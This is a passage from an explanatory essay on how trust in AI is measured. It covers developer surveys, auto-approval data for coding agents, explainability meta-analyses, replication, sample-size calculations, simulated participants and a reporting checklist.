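Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, runs an annual survey that asks about use of AI and trust in it. According to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), the share of respondents who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. But The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to Shein's article *Stack Overflow* (2025).

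Stack Overflow notes that the 2025 survey added a neutral answer, which could have drawn some people away from "trust". But that answer should also have drawn people away from "distrust", so it can't easily explain why distrust rose by 15 percentage points.

In the next survey, trust appeared to soar. Stack Overflow (2026) announced that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% a year earlier. But the possible answers had changed:

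| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% figure combines all the answers that begin with "I trust it". A developer who checks every line because AI code is often wrong could have reported distrust in 2025 and then chosen the first answer in 2026 without changing their opinion. That developer hardly trusts the AI by Lee and See's definition, which requires uncertainty and vulnerability. Counting only people willing to use AI for important decisions would put trust at 6.6% in the same data.

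The respondents are also an unusual group. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that they choose to take part, and that Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% reported visiting the site less for simple questions. Developers who have stopped visiting because a chatbot answers their questions are less likely to see the survey, so it may understate trust among the heaviest users of AI.

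### Approving an agent's actions

In April 2026, Stack Overflow ran a smaller survey on developers' use of AI agents, which can edit files and run commands by themselves. SecurityBrief US's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) reports that 59% of the survey's 1,100 respondents used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. But 63% rarely or never let an agent finish a task without human oversight, according to MSP Channel's *AI agents in the workplace*.

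Anthropic has published records of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can let it proceed automatically. New users fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the study.

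In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent, but adds that some may just be adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Dropouts could also explain part of the increase, because people who disliked the agent's work probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. The experienced group may therefore have been more trusting from the beginning.

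A developer who auto-approves an agent's actions may still review the work. She might let the agent run for half an hour, then read and test the changes before using any of the code. She could truthfully tell Stack Overflow that she never lets an agent finish without oversight, while Anthropic's records would show a fully auto-approved session.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki. They may have watched it more closely, or they may have interrupted more because they auto-approved more actions. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but those who auto-approve have to interrupt. Neither figure measures how often users read the agent's reasoning or found a mistake in it.

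### Using a tool without trusting it

A person can sensibly use an AI every day without trusting its answers. Suppose a programmer needs ten minutes to write a function. An AI drafts one in a minute, and she takes three minutes to check it. If half of the drafts are useless and she has to write those functions herself, the average time is 1 + 3 + (0.5 × 10) = 9 minutes. She saves an average of one minute per function, provided that her checks catch the bad drafts. She might use the AI all day and still say in a survey that she doesn't trust its accuracy.

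Use can also rise while trust falls because the mix of users changes. Enthusiasts usually try a new technology first. When employers later require everyone to use it, the number of users rises, but the newcomers lower the average trust rating even if nobody's opinion has changed. Frequent users also have more chances to discover a tool's mistakes. In many experiments, individual trust ratings are only weakly related to reliance, so there is no strong reason to expect national or worldwide averages of trust and use to move together.

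### Acceptance without an answer key

A high acceptance rate is not necessarily a sign of over-reliance, because it does not show whether the accepted answers were right. In the exchanges that Biswas and Lin analysed, users accepted about 71 of every 100 answers. Suppose 90 of those 100 were right. The acceptance rate would be the same whether users accepted 71 right answers and questioned all ten wrong ones, or accepted 61 right answers and all ten wrong ones.

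If users had accepted 95 answers, at least five of those would have been wrong. Even that wouldn't prove over-reliance, because the users may have had no way to tell that those answers were wrong. Auto-approval rates don't prove over-reliance either, because a developer who auto-approves 40% of sessions may have chosen the ones in which mistakes are rare or easy to undo.

Researchers could have specialists mark a random sample of logged answers right or wrong without seeing the users' replies, then compare how often users accepted right and wrong answers, as in an error-detection experiment. To test the effect of explanations, a company could show reasoning traces to a random half of its users and hide them from the rest. Li and Aral observe that only search companies can run experiments like this on their own search engines, and think the companies are unlikely to publish the results. Outside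 researchers could instead pay volunteers for permission to record several weeks of their browsing, which would at least capture the checks they make in other tabs.

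## Pooled evidence, replication and sample size

A single experiment with a few dozen people can easily produce a misleading result about what an explanation does. Researchers can guard against this by combining many studies in a *meta-analysis* or by replicating the experiment. Both are harder than in research on blood pressure, for example, because studies of trust in explanations rarely measure the same thing.

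### An average over 90 studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of about .2 between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them (.196 in the paper's table, .194 in its text). They call this moderate, but explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variance in trust. If every study had compared equal-sized groups with and without explanations, this correlation would correspond to trust ratings about 0.4 standard deviations higher with explanations.

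The results varied a lot around that average. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation seems to reflect real differences between the studies rather than chance. They estimate a variance of .009 in the true correlations, which puts most of them between 0 and .4. A designer who adds explanations to a new product might therefore see no change in trust, or a change twice the average.

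Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires and 30 with interviews or observation, so it is hard to tell what their average measures. For the invented office workers with the tax tool, explanations increased one measure of "trust", reduced another and left a third unchanged. If three teams had each published one of those results, a meta-analyst would have averaged them into a number that didn't describe anything the workers did. With interviews, someone also has to turn what people said into numbers before averaging them.

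A positive correlation also can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. A more informative analysis would pool the studies separately for each measure and split cases by whether the AI was right or wrong.

Task performance is easier to pool, because a correct decision counts as correct in every study. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that people generally did better with an AI and its explanations than with no help. But explanations improved performance only slightly over the AI's advice alone, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate.

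### Papers that never test anyone

Most papers on explainable AI can't contribute to a meta-analysis because they contain no human data. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Only 253 mentioned something like user evaluation or human feedback in the title or abstract, and only 128 of those (0.7% of the total) had tested an explanation on people. Thirteen of the 128 didn't report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number.

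The 0.7% is probably a serious undercount. The search would have caught "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", which is the usual phrase. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, did search for "user study" and found 220 suitable papers published by July 2022. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which had evaluated explanations with users. They point out that even if their own search missed nine papers in ten, the share would be only 7%. The conference survey suggests that the share could be higher than that, but on any of these figures most papers that propose an explanation method don't test it with users.

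Existing evaluations are often weak. Suh and colleagues describe some that asked people only a yes-or-no question about whether a method was explainable, and others that compared the method with an alternative containing grammatical mistakes. Some evaluations involved only two or three experts.

Of the 220 user studies that Peters and Carman reviewed, 88% gave no reason for their sample size. Among the 126 purely quantitative ones, 111 reported no power analysis, the standard calculation of how many people a study needs. Yet 150 of the 220 papers drew at least one conclusion about users or people in general. This is a harsh way to count, because a single sentence was enough, and "users prefer" counted as a generalization while "users preferred" did not. More worryingly, 107 of the 152 studies of lay users gave no sign that the researchers had asked whether participants had a technical background.

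### Repeating an experiment

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes how psychologists repeated a large set of their field's studies in 2015. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects were about half as large. Direct replications, which repeat the original procedure as closely as possible, are too rare among experiments on explanations and trust for anyone to calculate a comparable rate.

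One of the few replications concerns trust in automated government decisions. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an open-research group, lists a single attempt to repeat Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China and again found that explainability raised trust. Unlike the original, it found that accessibility, meaning whether outsiders can inspect the algorithm, also affected trust. The atlas therefore records the outcome as mixed, although the two studies agree about explanations. Both concern public trust, so they don't show whether an explanation helps anyone spot a wrong decision.

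The atlas lists no replication of the study by Fang and colleagues. Its editors warn that a missing record means only that nobody has indexed an attempt, so unlisted replications may well exist.

Researchers more often run *conceptual* replications, which test the same idea with a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) retested a 2018 finding by Berkeley Dietvorst and others that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its predictions. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals, with a bonus for accuracy. The finding held up well. When participants could shift the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't change the predictions.

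Bohlen and colleagues also showed half of their participants charts of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the model's predictions, which the 2018 study did not do. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of the others, which was not a significant difference. The charts could still have made people somewhat less likely or much more likely to choose the model, because only 180 people faced the choice and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +18 percentage points.

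People who saw the charts also made slightly smaller errors, by about 7 bikes on average. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that a 95% chance of detecting an effect that small would have required between 1,289 and about 2,000 participants, depending on the test.

A failed conceptual replication is hard to interpret because the new task may have caused the failure. Earlier studies had found that people over-rely on an AI less if they make their own decision before seeing its explanation. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports no such reduction. However, its explanations told people why the choice they had just made was worse than the AI's, and the paper suggests that this made the explanations unusually persuasive. The earlier finding may be wrong, or it may hold for explanations that don't criticize the person's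 choice.

Casolin and colleagues found no reliable benefit of explanations for reliance, and they cite four earlier studies with the same outcome. Five null results are more convincing than one, but all five experiments could have missed the same modest effect if they were small.

The shortage has partly practical causes. The economist Jason Collins has read hundreds of experimental papers on human–AI interaction and estimates that fewer than 10% had openly available data (*Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, 2025). About 20% of requests to authors brought the materials within a day, but most brought no reply. This is one reader's estimate, though it fits the more systematic evidence on sample sizes. Many experiments also depend on a purpose-built model or interface that outsiders can't reconstruct from the paper.

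Collins expects practitioners to try these studies' ideas and drop the ones that don't work, but doesn't expect a wave of failed replications, because replicating the studies costs too much. That seems right for a feature whose failure shows up in sales or usage, but it is less reassuring for explanations. If an explanation makes users happier but also makes them miss more errors, a company that tests it on user satisfaction will keep it.

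### How many people a study needs

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people judged 53.8% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation and 60.4% with the reasoning trace. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether that gap is real. The usual targets are a 5% significance level and 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is roughly:

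n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With the two percentages filled in:

n = 7.84 × (0.249 + 0.239) / 0.066² ≈ 880

If each person judges eight answers, that is 110 people per group. Palod and colleagues had 25 per group, or 200 judgments, which gives a power of about 27%, so if the trace helps by 6.6 points, an experiment of that size will miss the effect nearly three times out of four.

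When a small experiment finds a significant effect, it usually overestimates its size. With 200 judgments per group, the observed gap must reach about 9.7 points to be significant. If the true gap is 6.6 points, every significant result in the expected direction will overstate it by about 47% or more. When journals and authors favour significant results, these exaggerated estimates are the ones that reach a meta-analysis. This may be one reason the replications in psychology found effects only half as large as the originals.

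The figure of 110 is itself too low, because eight judgments by one person are not independent. A careful reader tends to do well on all of them and a careless one badly. If ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments and m is the number each person makes, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ:

| Correlation between one person's judgments | Judgments needed per group | People needed per group |
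|---|---|---|
| 0 | 880 | 110 |
| .05 | 1,190 | 149 |
| .10 | 1,500 | 187 |
| .20 | 2,110 | 264 |

Giving each person more problems helps less than one might expect. With a correlation of .10, raising the number of problems from 8 to 40 would give each person five times as much work, and the study would still need 108 people per group.

The correlation also depends on which measure the researcher uses. When half the answers are wrong, someone who accepts every answer is right exactly half the time, so overall accuracy may differ little from person to person. How often people accept wrong answers probably differs much more, since some accept nearly all of them and others very few. A study large enough to compare accuracy may therefore be too small to compare over-reliance.

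The calculation is only as reliable as the estimated gap it uses. *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) presents shared software for experiments on explanations and uses its own results to estimate how many participants other researchers would need to compare explanation methods. The estimate was 154 people for one dataset and 22,395 for another. An estimate as large as the second usually arises because the groups in the original experiment happened to score almost the same. The gap of 6.6 points is also uncertain, because with 200 judgments per group its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +16 points.

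It is better to base the sample size on the smallest gap that would matter in practice than on the effect an earlier experiment found. If a hospital would adopt an explanation that raised the accuracy of such verdicts from 55% to 60%, the study needs about 1,530 independent judgments per group.

### Problems are a sample too

A study that tests 10,000 people on the same eight physics problems will estimate the effect of reasoning traces very precisely, but only for those eight problems. To judge whether reasoning traces help with physics in general, researchers need to know how much the effect varies from problem to problem.

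The effect could vary widely between problems, because a trace may expose an algebra slip in one and hide a wrong assumption in another. If the true effect averages 6.6 points but varies between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points, then the average over eight randomly chosen problems has a standard error of 15/√8, or 5.3 points. That alone gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which adding participants would not reduce. To have 80% power to detect the average effect across physics problems in general, the researcher would need about 40 problems, even with unlimited participants.

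The statistics in a typical paper treat people as a random sample and problems as fixed. The paper then reports a general effect of explanations when it has shown an effect only on the problems the researchers picked. Studies can avoid this mistake by drawing problems at random from a large pool, giving different people different problems, and using a statistical model that allows for variation in both people and problems. The OpenHEXAI software draws its cases at random. Palod and colleagues did this in part, with four problems that everyone saw and four that varied.

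The explanations used in an experiment are also a sample. A language model asked to explain the same answer twice will usually write two different texts, and one may be clearer than the other. An experiment with only one explanation for each problem can't separate the effect of that kind of explanation from the effect of the particular texts it used.

### Choices made after the data arrive

A study of trust can easily measure ten outcomes, such as stated trust, agreement, over-reliance, under-reliance, confidence and reading time. If explanations have no effect and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real outcomes are correlated, which lowers the figure somewhat, but testing a second type of explanation raises it again. If the paper's title mentions only the one significant outcome, the study will look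 like a success.

Excluding participants creates the same problem less visibly. Three optional rules, such as removing people who failed an attention check, finished too quickly or gave the same rating throughout, allow eight versions of the dataset. This can bias results even when the researcher is honest, because it is more natural to re-examine a participant who finished in four minutes after a disappointing result than after a pleasing one.

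*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* describes these choices as a "garden of forking paths" and adds several that come with language models, including the choice of model, the wording of the prompt and the rules for converting the model's text into data. The paper is about experiments on AI agents, but a researcher who generates explanations for people to read makes some of the same choices. If the first batch of explanations has no effect, the researcher can generate another and publish the results without mentioning the first.

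Preregistration limits this freedom. Researchers record the main outcome, the sample size, the exclusion rules and the analysis before they collect data, and label anything else as exploratory. Ventura and colleagues, for example, preregistered their skin-lesion study, in which people's case-by-case ratings changed but their questionnaire scores did not reliably differ. A reader can check whether the plan named one of those measures as the main test. A vague plan does little to limit researchers' choices, because a rule such as "We will exclude inattentive participants" still allows them to use any of the eight datasets.

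### Models that disappear and workers who use them

An AI company may change or withdraw a model within months, and *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) warns that system updates can make studies difficult or impossible to replicate. If participants read fixed texts and someone saved the texts, another team can show them to new people even after the model is gone. When participants chatted with the model, every conversation was different, so a new team needs the same version of the model and the same hidden instructions. A model with downloadable weights is safer for such experiments because researchers can keep a copy.

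Repeating an experiment with its original explanations tests whether the result was real, but not whether it still applies to current models. Testing that requires new explanations from a current model, because newer models make fewer mistakes on school and exam problems, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. If the experiment with new explanations doesn't reproduce the result, researchers can't tell whether the original was a fluke unless someone also repeats it with the original explanations.

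A crowd worker who has to judge a chatbot's answer to a physics problem can paste the problem into another chatbot, and the study then partly measures whether two AI systems agree. If one worker in five did this and got 95% of the verdicts right, the two groups' measured accuracy at detecting errors would rise from 53.8% and 60.4% to about 62% and 67%. The gap between them would shrink from 6.6 points to 5.3, and the number of judgments needed per group would rise from 880 to about 1,280.

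Outside help distorts a study more if workers in one group use it more often than those in another. Participants who see only the AI's answer have more reason to seek help than those who get a full explanation. That help could improve their results enough to make explanations look useless. Written comments are vulnerable too, since participants may use an AI to write fluent accounts of why they trusted the one in the study.

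No method of preventing or detecting participants' AI use is perfect. Researchers can block pasting, but participants can photograph the screen. Researchers can record when someone leaves the browser tab, but that person may be answering a message. Supervised sessions work better but cost more. In a study of everyday use, researchers should record checks with a second chatbot instead of forbidding them, because people may do the same at home. At a minimum, researchers should tell participants whether they may use AI and ask afterwards whether they did, without cutting the pay of those who say yes.

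### Simulated participants

Some researchers deliberately use AI to answer in place of people. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it with language models as the participants. A model first extracts the materials, procedure, questions and analysis from the paper, links each to its source, and flags anything missing or contradictory. After a researcher corrects and approves this description, the tool writes code with two basic operations, showing information to a participant and asking a question.

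Twelve social scientists each tried the tool on a study they knew well. It flagged 98 issues in total, between 4 and 15 per study, and researchers took about 20 minutes to review a study. In one case, the rating scale in a paper's method section didn't match the scale used in the experiment. A mismatch like this could ruin a replication of a trust study without anyone noticing.

The 98 issues aren't a count of defects in the papers. In a demonstration with an old experiment on numerical estimates, the tool flagged values as missing that were in a scanned table it couldn't read. The 12 researchers rated the tool highly for its value to their work, but the review didn't test whether studies rebuilt this way replicate more accurately.

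Researchers can test a procedure on simulated participants. A run with 200 of them might reveal that the program shows the wrong explanation with question six, that nobody can reach the bonus threshold, or that the analysis code fails when someone accepts every answer, because d-prime is then undefined. Finding these faults before recruiting 200 radiologists would save a lot of money.

Simulated runs can't show how much people trust an explanation or how often they miss its errors. Liu and colleagues say such runs don't replace human evidence for claims about people, and they cite studies in which simulated answers changed with the phrasing of the prompt and the order of the options. Trust experiments are also hard to simulate because a language model isn't in a hurry, doesn't get bored partway through a reasoning trace and loses nothing by accepting a wrong dose. It may also miss the same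 errors as the model that wrote the explanation, or notice errors that no hurried person would.

The tool lets researchers ask a simulated participant a question and then leave it out of the participant's memory. A trust question asked in the middle of the task therefore can't influence the simulated participant's next decision, though it might influence a person's.

A simulation could still suggest which of ten explanation designs to try first, if human experiments had already shown that simulated and human results agree for that kind of task. Simulated data are a poor basis for choosing a sample size because simulated participants may vary much less than real ones, which would make the calculated sample too small.

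### What to report

Ma and colleagues offer a checklist for studies of explanations, which asks about preregistration, budget, choice of task, target population, attention checks, interface design, pilot tests, pay and exclusions. It is a good start, but it was written for experiments that share the same software, so it doesn't ask for details such as the explanation texts. A fuller report of a study on trust in AI explanations would include:

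- what participants had to trust: a single answer, the explanation, the whole system or AI in general
- the exact wording, order and response options of every question, including any that the researchers reversed or dropped
- the system's usual accuracy, the share of wrong outputs in the experiment, whether those errors were natural or planted, and what participants knew about all this
- every explanation in full, with the model version, prompt, settings and date, or complete transcripts if participants chatted with the model
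- what the raters knew, preferably measured by how well they or similar people solve the same problems without AI, and whether they were allowed to use other AI tools
- any time limit, how long participants actually took, how long the explanations were, and whether people answered before or after seeing the advice
- the base pay, what each kind of right and wrong response earned or cost, and the average amount paid
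- the exclusion rules, when the researchers set them, how many people they removed from each group, and the results with those people put back
- the analysis plan, with the main outcome, the reason for the sample size, how the analysis treats people and problems, and any departures from the plan
- the data, with one row for each judgment that identifies the person, the problem, the AI's answer, the correct answer, and the participant's first and final answers

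With data in that form, other researchers can calculate agreement, over-reliance or d-prime themselves, and a future meta-analysis can compare the same measure across studies even if the original papers reported different ones.
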